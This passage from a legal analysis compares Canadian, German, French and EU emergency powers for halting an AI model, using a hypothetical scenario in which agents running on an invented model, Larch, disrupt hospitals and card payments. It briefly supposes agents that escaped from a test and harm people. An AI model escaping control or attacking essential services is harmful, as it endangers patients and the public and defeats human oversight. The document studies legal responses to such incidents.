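Officials could gather most of this evidence in an evening if the hospitals and the developer cooperated. The formal explanation to Parliament is not due until seven sitting days after the declaration, so they would have some time to present it well, but the evidence has to exist when cabinet decides. A forecast of harm would be much harder to defend under this standard than harm that has already happened, which is fairly easy to document.

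To survive a Charter challenge, the order should also name the machines or the model and cover only the parts of Canada where a halt would help. If it made cloud companies tell the police which customers were running the model, it would need a clear standard for when the companies must report and a limit on what they hand over, both of which the 2022 rules on banks lacked.

### Rulings that came years later

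The first legal challenge to the 2022 emergency was filed on 17 February, while the emergency was still in force. One challenger also asked for a temporary suspension of the measures, but the government ended the emergency before the hearing on 25 February. Mosley's ruling came almost two years after that hearing, and the appeal ruling almost four. The Supreme Court has set filing deadlines running into May 2027, so its decision will probably come more than five years after the emergency ended.

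A developer could therefore win its case without getting its model back online any sooner. Mosley heard the challenge to the 2022 measures even though they had ended, partly because governments might otherwise declare a similar emergency again without knowing the legal limits. His ruling may make the next cabinet more careful, but the Clerk's warning in 2022 did not stop the declaration.

The developer might care more about compensation than about a late victory in court. The Canadian Act, unlike the British one, requires the government to pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss because of emergency measures. This covers things "purported to be done" under the Act, so a company might be able to claim without first proving that the halt was unlawful. In return, it would have to give up its right to sue the government over the halt. The government could cap payments by regulation,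 but without a cap, switching off a popular model for even a week could be expensive.

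## Do Germany's emergency provisions fit a technological crisis?

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, has several emergency provisions, but they would be little help in halting AI. They mostly determine which government commands the police and troops in a crisis, and hardly any apply to private companies. In the live-incident case, a state official could probably use ordinary police law to order a data centre to disconnect the model that night. A nationwide ban would probably need a new federal statute, which parliament could pass in a week or two if it had to.

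### The legacy of Article 48

The emergency provisions are narrow because of the experience of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary if public safety was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use troops and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and property. Presidents invoked the article more than 250 times, according to Starski (2020), who describes it as the example today's rules are meant to avoid.

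Article 48 would be very convenient for a government that wanted to halt AI, because it had a vague trigger and no closed list of measures. West Germany's parliament wanted to avoid such a provision. When it added most of the present provisions in 1968, after intense public debate, it divided emergencies into types with separate conditions and tried to preserve parliamentary control even during a war. It also wanted to end the special rights that the United States, Britain and France had kept to protect their troops in Germany, which would lapse only once German law gave the country's own authorities similar powers.

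Some German scholars think the country's emergency provisions are too complicated and too narrow to work in a real crisis. One of them, Klaus Stern, argued that no constitution can foresee every emergency, so the executive must be able to go beyond the text when the constitutional order is at stake. Starski reports that neither the courts nor other scholars have accepted this, partly because the legislators of 1968 meant to rule out unwritten powers. A German chancellor acting without a statute would therefore be in a weaker legal position than a US president, who can at least argue that Congress has been silent on the matter.

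### What the provisions allow

| Provision | What must be happening | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 35 | A natural disaster or especially grave accident | A state can call in outside police, federal agencies and troops; if several states are in danger, the federal government can send police and troops itself |
| Article 91 | Imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the country or a state | The federal government can take command of state police if the state cannot or will not act |
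| Article 80a | A "state of tension", or special approval by the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament | Statutes written in advance come into effect |
| Articles 115a to 115l | An armed attack on Germany, under way or imminent | The federal government can instruct state authorities, parliament can legislate faster, and a small joint committee can replace it if it cannot meet |
| Article 81 | The Bundestag rejects an urgent bill after the chancellor has lost its support | The bill can become law if the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the states, agrees |

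Most of these provisions are unsuitable for the live-incident case. Agents that stop surgery at several hospitals do not threaten the existence of the state, so Article 91 would not apply unless they also disabled something like the government's own networks. Even then, the federal government would gain command of more police officers, who would still need a law allowing them to switch off a company's machines. The defence provisions are written for an armed attack, which would exclude agents that had escaped from a test. Article 81 is meant to help a minority government pass laws during a deadlock, and the Bundestag can take four weeks to reconsider a bill before the bill becomes law without its consent.

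Article 80a is the exception, because some of the statutes it can activate let the government direct businesses. One of the most important, a 1960s law on securing the economy, allows the federal government to regulate almost every aspect of commerce if the market fails, so long as the government causes as little disruption as possible. The government has used this law to prepare decrees on rationing fuel and gas.

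A state of tension needs a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, and most scholars think it requires a growing risk of armed conflict with another country. But the Bundestag can also approve the use of a particular statute without declaring a state of tension, generally by a simple majority. This is probably the closest thing in the Basic Law to a power over AI companies, but it has two weaknesses. First, Article 80a covers laws about defence, including the protection of civilians, so a developer would object that a software accident is unrelated to defence. Second, the economic law is meant to maintain supplies. Ministers might be able to reserve electricity or computing capacity for hospitals and leave none for an AI model, but a direct ban would be harder to justify under a law about shortages.

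### Could an AI incident be an "especially grave accident"?

Article 35 fits the facts of the live-incident case best, and two rulings on hijacked aircraft explain what it covers. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) traces the Aviation Security Act to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. The Act allowed the defence minister to have a passenger plane shot down if someone was about to use it to kill people. The court struck this power down, holding that it violated the dignity of the innocent people on board and that Article 35 did not let troops use military weapons.

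To reach that result, the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) had to define an especially grave accident. It accepted the definition in the defence ministry's guidelines: major damage that particularly affects the public and results from human wrongdoing or technical deficiencies. The examples are a serious air or rail crash, a nuclear accident, and a power failure that affects essential services. The court added that an event can be an accident even if somebody causes it on purpose.

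An AI attack on hospitals looks a lot like the power failure. Whether anybody had launched the agents deliberately would also matter less than in Canada, because Article 35 covers both malfunctions and deliberate harm.

The court's two panels, called Senates, later disagreed about parts of this judgment, so all the judges sat together. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) now allowed military weapons, but only in events "on a catastrophic scale". A danger does not qualify merely because a state's police cannot cope with it. The accident must already have begun, although the government need not wait for the damage if catastrophic harm is almost certain to follow soon. The judges noted that the legislators of 1968 had been thinking of the North German floods of 1962, but held that Article 35 could still cover other threats that fit its wording. A developer would therefore have a weak argument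 if it claimed that Article 35 excludes AI agents because nobody in 1968 had heard of them.

In the live-incident case, the accident has clearly begun, so the argument would be about its scale. Cancelled operations at several hospitals might fall short of a catastrophe if ambulances could take urgent patients elsewhere. A nationwide failure of card payments would strengthen the government's case, and deaths would strengthen it much more.

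But winning that argument would only give the government more people to send, and it might not need Article 35's disaster powers to send the most useful ones. The 2012 decision distinguishes technical support from a deployment, in which troops use force, threaten it or otherwise help to enforce an order. Military cyber specialists could therefore help a hospital rebuild its network at the hospital's request, even without a grave accident. Sending soldiers into a data centre to disconnect machines against the operator's will would be a deployment. It would have to be a last resort, and the soldiers would still need a statute authorising what they did to the company.

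If the accident endangered several states, the whole federal cabinet would also have to approve the deployment. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to make an exception for urgency and struck down a rule that let the defence minister decide alone (*Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). The cabinet requirement is a serious problem when a hijacked plane is ten minutes from a city, but less so for an AI halt, since ministers could probably confer by telephone within an hour or two.

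### Ordinary police law

A halt order would more likely rest on state police law, which applies without a declared emergency. The states are mainly responsible for policing, and their police laws contain a general clause for dangers that no specific rule covers. In Hesse, where Frankfurt has many data centres, section 11 of the public safety law lets the police and other safety authorities take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public safety or order in an individual case. Public safety includes people's lives and health, so the danger to patients who cannot have surgery would easily qualify.

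Suppose that Larch, the invented model from the UK example, is running in a Frankfurt data centre. An official in Hesse could order the company that controls the machines to disconnect them, without an emergency declaration or a parliamentary vote. The company need not have done anything wrong, because police law makes people responsible for dangers from their property as well as their conduct. The official could therefore choose between the developer and the cloud company, and would normally pick whichever could stop the agents faster.

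It would be harder to act against a second data centre that ran Larch only for harmless customers. If that copy had no part in the attack, its operator might count as an uninvolved person. Officials can give such a person orders only when a serious danger is already present and they have no other way to avert it, and the state generally has to pay compensation. The Pennsylvania court that upheld business closures in 2020 was less strict than German police law, because it did not require a link between each business and the danger.

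If the company refused, officials could impose penalty payments or have a technician disconnect the machines at the company's expense. In Germany, a formal challenge to an official order usually suspends it until the challenge is resolved. An official who wanted Larch off that night would therefore have to declare the order immediately enforceable and explain in writing why it could not wait. (Police officers acting on the spot in an urgent case are exempt.) The company could then ask an administrative court to restore the suspension, but it would probably lose because operations were being cancelled.

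The general clause has limits that would matter if a halt lasted more than one night. An order from Hesse does not bind a data centre in Bavaria, so a nationwide halt would need matching orders from every state where the model runs. A developer might also argue that specific laws displace the general clause, particularly the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission its own power to withdraw models.

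The order would also become harder to justify the longer it lasted. German constitutional law requires parliament itself to decide questions essential to basic rights, and the longer and broader a restriction is, the less a vague clause can support it. In spring 2020, the states based their pandemic lockdowns largely on a general clause in the federal Infection Protection Act. Most courts accepted this at first, but some judges doubted that it could continue indefinitely, and in November the Bundestag added a list of specific measures to the Act. By the same reasoning, police law could support an order to disconnect some machines in Frankfurt for a few days, but probably not a six-month ban on training large models.

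### State disaster laws

Each state also has a disaster protection law, which usually lets the head of a district or the mayor of a city declare a disaster. The district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld did so in 2021 after a computer attack. A declaration puts fire brigades, aid organisations and public agencies under a single command, and some of these laws also let officials call on private resources. Bavaria's, for example, lets the authorities demand services from anyone and use their property.

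In the live-incident case, a district could use such powers to borrow servers for a hospital or to make a software contractor send engineers. These powers would add less to the halt itself, because the police can already order the machines off. A district's authority also ends at its boundary, and the data centre is unlikely to be in the same district as the hospitals.

### A federal statute in about a week

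The best model for a nationwide halt is a law that parliament passed during the pandemic. By spring 2021, the federal government thought that some states were not applying agreed restrictions firmly enough, but it had no power to impose them itself. Instead of using the Basic Law's emergency provisions, it proposed an amendment to the Infection Protection Act, which became known as the "federal emergency brake". The Bundestag passed it on 21 April, according to Lex-Atlas' *The Summary Proceedings before the Federal Constitutional Court*, eight days after the cabinet approved the draft.

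The brake worked automatically. Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’* explains that if a district had more than 100 new infections per 100,000 residents in a week, limits on social contact and a curfew from 10 pm applied there two days later. The law also closed schools at higher infection rates and was due to expire by the end of June.

Opponents challenged the curfew directly in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 5 May the court refused to suspend it while considering the case, but cautioned that this did not mean the curfew was constitutional, according to its *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021). In November it upheld the curfews and contact limits. Its *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) holds that, even in a pandemic, such measures must meet the usual standards for restricting basic rights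 "in every respect". For AI, this means that an ordinary statute can impose very severe restrictions if parliament can show they are proportionate, but calling the situation an emergency would not excuse a weak justification.

An AI brake would have to differ from the original in at least two ways. There is nothing like an infection rate to measure, so the law could not easily take effect automatically, and an official would have to decide when to use it. The law also could not simply ban Larch, because Article 19 of the Basic Law requires a statute that restricts basic rights to apply generally, not just to a single case. Parliament would need to describe a type of danger, such as a model whose agents are disrupting essential services, and let a federal agency order a halt when it found such a danger.

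The agency's order might be easier to defend against a legal challenge from the developer than against one from the data centre's operator. The Basic Law generally protects the property and business freedom of companies only if they are based in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. A developer in San Francisco might therefore be unable to rely on those rights, while the data centre's German operator could.

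Parliament can shorten its usual procedure if most members want to, and might pass a law halting AI faster than it passed the pandemic "emergency brake" in 2021. Until then, the federal government would have to persuade the states to act under their own police laws. If Hesse switched off its copies of Larch but a neighbouring state waited for more evidence, the agents could keep operating from that state.

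## Could France's emergency regimes halt AI?

In the live-incident case, France's prime minister could probably halt an AI model across the whole country without persuading regional governments, as a German chancellor would have to. But the power would come from case law, because none of France's emergency statutes clearly lets the government switch off a company's software. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled on a TikTok ban in the French territory of New Caledonia. It held that in exceptional circumstances the government may cut off an online service without a statute authorizing it, but that this ban was unlawful.

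### The regimes side by side

France created most of these regimes in response to a particular crisis. The 1955 state of emergency, for instance, dates from the Algerian war, and the health emergency dates from COVID-19.

| Regime | What must be happening | Time limit | Use in the live-incident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of emergency (law of 1955) | Imminent peril from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity | 12 days, unless Parliament extends it | Officials could requisition machines, but could cut off online services only over terrorism |
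| Health emergency (law of 2020) | A health disaster that endangers the population | One month, unless Parliament extended it | None, because it lapsed in 2022 |
| State of siege (Article 36 of the Constitution) | Imminent peril from a foreign war or an armed uprising | 12 days, unless Parliament extends it | None, since it mainly gives police powers to the army |
| Article 16 of the Constitution | A grave threat to the state and an interruption in the work of its constitutional authorities | None, but the Constitutional Council can review it after 30 days | Almost any measure, if the conditions were met |
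| National security alert (law of 2026) | A grave and present threat to national security | Two months, unless Parliament extends it | It could help protect hospitals, but gives no power over the developer |
| Exceptional circumstances (case law) | A grave crisis that the government cannot deal with under existing rules | As long as the measure is indispensable | The best basis for withdrawing a model |

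The health emergency regime might have suited an AI incident well. The law required a "health disaster" but did not say that a disease had to cause it, so an AI incident that closed operating theatres might have qualified. The law also originally let the prime minister restrict the freedom to do business to end the disaster. A government that wanted those powers today would need a new law.

The national security alert, which Parliament created in August 2026, also has a promising trigger. Under *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), a threat to national security includes a threat to "activities essential to the life of the Nation", which could easily cover hospitals and payments. *Amendement N° DN138* (Récalde, Pic and colleagues, 2026), published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, criticised the trigger's wording because people could disagree widely about when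 a threat was grave and present. It proposed requiring the government to inform Parliament within three days, followed by a debate. The amendment failed, but the final law requires ministers to inform both chambers without delay.

The powers that come with an alert are less useful, because the law limits them to a closed list written mainly for war. According to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), an opinion on the bill, the existing regimes were either too close to a state of war or too focused on public order to support a rapid response to a major conflict in Europe. The government could require people to pass a background check and get permission before they accessed a payment processor's systems, in person or remotely. This might keep out a suspicious contractor, but it would not stop agents that had already broken in. The health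 minister could give hospitals operating instructions, perhaps including an order to disconnect from outside networks, but nothing on the list would make the developer withdraw its model.

### The 1955 law and online services

Governments have declared a state of emergency under the 1955 law several times, always because of unrest or terrorism. Ministers do this by decree, and only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days, as it did repeatedly between 2015 and 2017. An attack that closed several hospitals could arguably be a "public calamity", so the trigger is a smaller problem than the powers. The text in Légifrance's *Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence* (1955) lets the authorities:

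- ban people or vehicles from moving around at set times and places, and bar individuals from an area;
- place people under house arrest, which the government did to climate activists in 2015;
- close theatres, bars and other meeting places, and ban gatherings;
- dissolve groups that take part in serious disorder;
- authorise police to check identities and search bags and vehicles, for up to 24 hours at a time;
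- order people to hand in weapons;
- search homes and other premises, if the decree or the law extending the emergency expressly allows it;
- requisition people, property and services;
- cut off online services that incite or glorify terrorism.

The last power is the only one that applies to online services, and it covers only those that incite or praise terrorism. A model does neither merely by attacking a hospital, even if a terrorist group launched the agents, because the power depends on what the service communicates and not on who uses it.

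Officials might try to use the search power to remove the machines running the model. But they would need serious reasons to think that a person whose behaviour threatened public order frequented the premises. They may seize equipment only if they cannot copy the data during the search, and must normally return it within 15 days. The power could work against a criminal's own server, but it would be poorly suited to a commercial data centre where the threat came from software that nobody was directing.

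Requisition is more promising. Suppose that Larch, the invented model from the earlier examples, is running in a data centre near Paris. The government could requisition the machines and switch them off, but it would have to compensate their owner. It might not need a state of emergency, because a prefect, the state's representative in a department, can already requisition property and services in urgent cases if public safety requires it and the prefect's own resources are not enough. As in Canada, however, taking over known machines would not stop the developer from serving French users from another country.

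### Article 16

Article 16 lets the president take whatever measures a crisis demands, including ones that would normally need an Act of Parliament. The translation in Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic (1958)* (1958) sets out two conditions:

1. There is a "grave and immediate threat" to the institutions of the Republic, the nation's independence, its territory or its ability to fulfil its international commitments.
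2. Something has interrupted the "proper functioning of the constitutional governmental authorities".

The live-incident case fails the second condition because the president can still meet ministers, the government can issue decrees and Parliament can vote. It may also fail the first, because an attack on hospitals does not necessarily threaten the institutions of the Republic. An AI incident might meet both conditions if agents had disabled the government's communications so thoroughly that ministers could not give orders.

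Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four retired generals had seized power in Algiers. The Constitutional Council, which the president must consult first, agreed that both conditions were met, including the second, even though the government in Paris was still working. It noted that the rebels had detained the most senior officials in Algeria and a member of the government, and were issuing orders that only Parliament or the government could lawfully issue. A president could cite this as a precedent for reading Article 16 generously, but AI agents that had disrupted hospitals would not have displaced public officials as the rebels did.

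The revolt collapsed within days, yet de Gaulle kept the special powers until the end of September. Since 2008, the Constitution has allowed the head of either chamber of Parliament, or 60 members of either one, to ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using them still hold. After 60 days the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it can do so again at any time after that. It publishes an opinion but cannot end the powers itself. The ordinary courts are also a weak check, since the Conseil d'État held in 1962 that it could not review a president's decision to invoke Article 16.

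### The TikTok ban

In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia over a plan to change who could vote in its provincial elections, and several people died. On 14 May the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. According to The Local, he claimed people were using the app to organise and encourage the violence. The public telecoms operator helped cut off access the next day. A state of emergency began the same day and expired 12 days later, but Attal did not lift the ban until 29 May.

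The 1955 law did not cover the ban, because terrorism was not the reason for it. Heise's *Without a law* reports that neither the government nor the judges found a basis in ordinary law. The summary of arguments in an urgent ruling by the Conseil d'État (2024) records that the ban rested "exclusively" on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances. Judges developed this doctrine during the First World War. In 1918, for example, the Conseil d'État upheld a decree that suspended civil servants' legal right to see their files before being disciplined.

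Rights groups and residents asked the urgent applications judge to suspend the ban immediately. The judge refused on 23 May because they had not shown that it had any immediate and concrete effect on them, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. Other social networks and the press were still available.

The full ruling came on 1 April 2025, and the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the ban. It held that the government may go beyond its normal powers if neither ordinary law nor any emergency regime meets the needs of the moment. Declaring a state of emergency does not prevent this. For cutting off an online service, the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, the court's English summary, lists three conditions:

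1. The interruption must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical alternative that restricts rights less may be immediately available.
3. The interruption may last only as long as it takes to find such an alternative and put it in place.

The judges accepted that the riots were serious enough for Attal to block TikTok for a time, since he had no other technical means at hand. But he had imposed a total ban with no end date, linked only to the continuing disorder. He should have made it depend on whether a less drastic measure was possible, such as blocking some of the app's features, if necessary with TikTok's help. They therefore ruled that the ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and access to information.

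La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that challenged the ban, also argued that European human rights law allows limits on expression only if a law provides for them. The court replied that its case law on exceptional circumstances was well established, so people could reasonably foresee such a measure. The European Court of Human Rights might disagree. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers and undermine the rule of law.

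That concern seems justified. In 2015 Parliament gave ministers a power to cut off online services, but limited it to terrorism. The ruling lets the government go beyond that limit if the crisis is grave enough. Under the American *Youngstown* decision, by contrast, Congress's refusal to grant a power weighs heavily against a president who claims it. A French government would therefore have an easier legal argument for halting AI than an American one, though partly because French law protects Parliament's choices less strictly in a crisis.

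### A halt order that could survive

The court's description of exceptional circumstances suits the live-incident case well. It includes events that immediately endanger people's health or their access to essential services, if the situation is particularly grave. Cancelled operations and failed payments are events of both kinds, and hospital records could show how grave the situation was.

The prime minister would also have to show that existing powers were not enough. A requisition would probably be enough for the data centre near Paris, so using the exceptional-circumstances doctrine there would be risky. It would be safer to use the doctrine only for measures that a requisition could not achieve, such as requiring the developer to stop offering Larch in France or requiring telecoms companies to block its servers. The developer might reply that the European Commission could act under the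 EU's AI Act. The government would then need evidence that the Commission could not stop the agents that night.

Much of the argument would be about technical alternatives to a complete withdrawal. As in the UK example, an offer to suspend the attackers' accounts would not be convincing. The developer would do better to offer to stop Larch from operating other computers while letting it answer questions in text, much like blocking some of TikTok's features. If the developer's engineers could do this within an hour and it would stop the attack, the government could not lawfully insist on a complete withdrawal. If they needed two days, the government could take Larch offline for those two days.

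An order that lasted "until the hospitals recover" would repeat the mistake of 2024. The prime minister could instead withdraw Larch for 72 hours, tell the developer to report every 12 hours on possible alternatives, and promise to restore access as soon as an alternative worked. An extension would require new evidence that nothing less would stop the agents.

The three conditions would matter less for an order to stop a training run, because the public does not communicate through an unfinished model. The developer would rely mainly on its property rights and its freedom to do business. But the order would still have to be indispensable. As in the UK, investigators would therefore need to link the run to the attack.

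Enforcement would be harder in mainland France, which has several large networks and many smaller ones, than in New Caledonia, where one public operator played a central part in the block. The exceptional-circumstances doctrine also carries no serious criminal penalty for disobedience, because only a statute can create one under French law. Against a developer with no presence in France, the government would therefore have to rely on blocking.

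A developer that did obey could immediately apply to the urgent applications judge, who is supposed to rule within 48 hours when a fundamental freedom is at stake. It could show an immediate and concrete effect more easily than TikTok's users did, because it would be losing customers every hour. The government would have to answer with evidence from the hospitals and explain why a narrower measure was not yet ready.

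## Could the European Union's crisis instruments halt AI?

The EU has one general crisis power that might support a halt order, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An order under it could bind companies in all 27 member countries at once, whereas a French or German order applies only in that country. But Article 122 deals with economic difficulties, and judges might not accept that an attack on hospitals qualifies. Using it would also be too slow for the first hours of the live-incident case. The EU's newer crisis law, which has applied since May 2026, contains no power to switch anything off and could interfere with a national halt order.

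Like the US federal government, the EU has only the powers that its founding documents give it. Its lawyers would have to find a treaty article or an existing EU law that authorizes a halt to AI, because they could not rely on a general duty to protect the public.

### What Article 122 says

The first paragraph of Article 122 lets the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, adopt "the measures appropriate to the economic situation". It gives severe difficulties in the supply of products, especially energy, only as an example. The Council must act on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States". The second paragraph covers financial help for countries in difficulty, so only the first could support a halt order.

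A proposal passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. The country that hosts a developer or its data centres therefore could not block a halt on its own. The directly elected European Parliament has no vote. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains how Parliament has tried to compensate. Since 2024 Parliament's rules have invited the Commission's president to explain any planned use of the article, and its legal committee checks whether the article was the right legal basis. A measure is not unlawful merely because the Commission ignored the invitation.

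### From farm policy to Russian assets

Article 122 goes back to the treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957. Mańko counts 137 measures under the original version by 2010, in areas such as farming, fisheries and energy. The Council then began to use the article for larger crises. It lent money to Ireland and Portugal during the debt crisis, set up the recovery fund after COVID-19, and adopted five regulations on energy in 2022. One of those regulations limited how much revenue some electricity producers could keep, so the Council can use the article to impose obligations on private companies as well as to provide funding.

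In May 2025 the Council used Article 122 to create SAFE, a scheme that offers member countries up to €150 billion in defence loans. In December it used the article again to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen. The EU had first frozen these assets in 2022 through sanctions, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months, as SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy, explains. A single government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. Under Article 122, a majority could keep the assets frozen with one vote.

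The resulting *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) is the closest EU precedent for a halt order. It prohibits any transfer of the assets to or for Russia's central bank, so the private firms that hold them cannot make transfers they would otherwise have to make. The firms must report what they hold every three months. Russia cannot enforce claims in the EU for losses the ban causes, which protects the firms much as clause 6 of the British draft order would protect a data centre operator.

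The Council also acted quickly once governments agreed. Their ambassadors approved the ban on a Thursday afternoon, according to Euronews (2025). The Council adopted it the next day, and it was in force by that Sunday.

### Parliament's case against the defence loans

Parliament asked the EU's Court of Justice in August 2025 to annul the SAFE regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises Parliament's two arguments. The first is that SAFE is industrial policy for the defence sector, so the EU should have adopted it under Article 173, which gives Parliament a vote. The second is that the Council did not adequately explain why it chose Article 122.

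The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The case was still open in May 2026, when the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told a member of Parliament that a defeat would not automatically stop the scheme. *Kubilius* (Bonini, 2026) reports that Parliament itself has asked the Court to keep SAFE's effects in place if it annuls the regulation, to give the EU time to pass a replacement. Meanwhile the loans continue, and Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) covers one from late October.

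In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court to uphold the regulation but warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal. The asset ban may be more vulnerable. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the ban is still mainly foreign policy, and that the Council used an economic article to avoid the unanimous vote that foreign policy requires. The same objection would apply to a halt order, because the Council would be using an economic article to deal with a threat to public safety.

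### Would a halt be "appropriate to the economic situation"?

The Council's best argument would begin with the failed card payments, rather than with the hospitals as in Britain. If people across a country cannot pay by card, shops lose sales and suppliers go unpaid, which is clearly an economic problem.

The asset ban strengthens this argument. The Council justified it by predicting that Russia would spend any released money on its war and on sabotage and cyberattacks in Europe, and that these would harm the European economy. A halt order would need a much shorter chain of reasoning, because agents running on Larch, the invented model from the earlier examples, have stopped the payments, and withdrawing Larch would help to restart them. The Court also held in 1972 that an earlier version of Article 122 gave the Council wide discretion. Mańko reports that the head of the Commission's legal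 service, writing privately, has taken the view that even a non-economic measure can qualify if it has significant economic consequences.

The Council's lawyers read the article more narrowly. In a 2020 opinion on the pandemic recovery fund, they concluded that measures under the article must be economic, temporary and a response to an emergency. They also thought the article's example of severe supply difficulties shows how serious the economic situation has to be. One evening of failed payments might not reach that level, although several days probably would.

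A developer could add that the Council had chosen the wrong procedure. Rules on which products companies may sell in the EU normally come under Article 114, which was the main basis for the AI Act and gives Parliament a vote. Article 122 applies "without prejudice" to other procedures, and the Council's lawyers took this to mean that governments must not use it to avoid those procedures. The Council could reply that the ordinary procedure usually takes many months and the payments are failing now. That is a good defence of a halt of a week or two, but it would be a poor one for a permanent ban on a type of model.

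The Council could probably defend a short halt while payments were failing, especially if the failures had spread to several countries. If the agents had attacked only hospitals, the Council would have to present cancelled operations as an economic difficulty, and a judge could fairly call that a pretext. A ruling against SAFE would make even the argument based on payments riskier, depending on the Court's reasons.

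A developer could sue without waiting for the European Parliament to do so. To challenge an ordinary EU law, a company must show that the law affects it almost as if it named the company. Measures under Article 122 are not legislation in the EU's formal sense, so a company usually needs to show only that the measure affects it directly and needs no further steps to apply. The developer could also ask the EU's General Court to suspend the halt until judgment, but as in Britain, that request would probably fail while the damage was continuing.

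Speed and enforcement are practical weaknesses. The Commission would have to draft a proposal, and enough governments would have to accept the evidence against Larch. SAFE took ten weeks from proposal to adoption. A halt could be adopted much faster, but would probably still take at least a day or two. The asset ban sets no penalties of its own, so if the Council copied it, national authorities would have to make companies comply.

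Article 122 would therefore be most useful a few days into the crisis, after the first national orders. If Germany and France had switched Larch off but a third country had not, an EU regulation could extend the shutdown to that country, even if it voted against the regulation. Countries that lose such votes may retaliate by blocking later decisions that need unanimity, a risk that SIEPS raises about the asset ban.

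### A law for keeping goods and services moving

The EU's other general instrument grew out of the first weeks of COVID-19, when member countries closed borders and kept scarce supplies for themselves. Germany, for example, restricted exports of face masks in March 2020, even to its neighbours. The European Parliament and Council's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to prevent a repeat. It has applied since 29 May 2026 and has two stages:

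- **Vigilance mode** is for a threat that could become an emergency within six months. National authorities monitor the supply of goods and services on a list that the Council draws up, and companies can decline to answer their questions.
- **Emergency mode** is for a crisis that severely disrupts the free movement of goods, services or people. It also covers severe disruption to supply chains if countries are responding in different ways or are likely to.

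The Council activates either mode on a proposal from the Commission, for up to six months, and can extend it by up to six months at a time. A board of national representatives advises the Commission. Parliament helped pass the Act but has no vote on activation.

An AI attack could be the kind of crisis the Act describes. The crisis must be unexpected, but the Act's preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example, alongside earthquakes and forest fires, so a developer's argument that people had predicted AI attacks for years should not rule one out. Showing the necessary cross-border effects is harder. Cancelled surgery in one country can seriously harm patients but does not necessarily stop anything from crossing a border. Payment services are the more clearly cross-border part of the live-incident case, but they are outside the Act's scope, as are energy and computer chips.

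If the Council activated emergency mode, the Commission would gain little power over a developer. It could require companies to answer questions about stocks, production and supply problems within a deadline of up to 20 working days, or to explain why they cannot. It could not ask which customers are running Larch. The Commission could also send a "priority-rated request", which asks a company to supply certain goods ahead of its other orders. This might help a hospital obtain replacement servers. But the company can refuse, and it risks a fine, of at most €100,000, only if it accepts and then breaks its promise deliberately or through gross negligence. Other tools, which speed up product approvals and let countries buy supplies together, are also meant to increase supply, not to restrict it as a halt order would.

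The strictest rules in the Act apply to governments. During emergency mode, Article 21 prohibits member countries from responding to the crisis with:

- measures that have no time limit;
- export bans on goods or services that the Council has listed as relevant to the crisis;
- restrictions on cross-border services that cause shortages of those listed goods or services or disrupt their supply;
- measures that discriminate between EU companies according to where they are based.

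Suppose Larch runs in a Dublin data centre that also hosts software for Danish hospitals, and the Council has activated emergency mode and listed cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service. If the Irish government switched off the whole building, it would cut off a listed service to another member country, and the cloud company could ask an Irish court to apply Article 21 that day. An order to disconnect only the machines running Larch would be much safer legally, because it would be unlikely to cause a shortage of cloud computing. It would still need an end date. France's TikTok ban had none, so it would have broken this rule if the Act had applied to it.

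The Council could reduce the problem by leaving AI and cloud services off the list or by not activating emergency mode. Governments also remain responsible for national security and for maintaining law and order. Ireland could rely on that responsibility, but it would still be defending its halt against an EU crisis law.

### The solidarity clause and national security

Article 222 of the same treaty, known as the solidarity clause, requires the EU and its members to help a country that suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, if that country asks. An attack by AI agents that closed several hospitals could well count as a man-made disaster. Other countries might then send cyber specialists, equipment or even troops to help the hospitals recover. The clause does not let anyone give orders to a private company, so no one could use it to make the developer withdraw Larch.

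Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". This makes it harder for the EU to justify a halt on security grounds, and is one reason the Council would have to emphasise the economy. It also gives a national government some protection when its halt order affects companies elsewhere in the EU. But in a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

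### The AI Act

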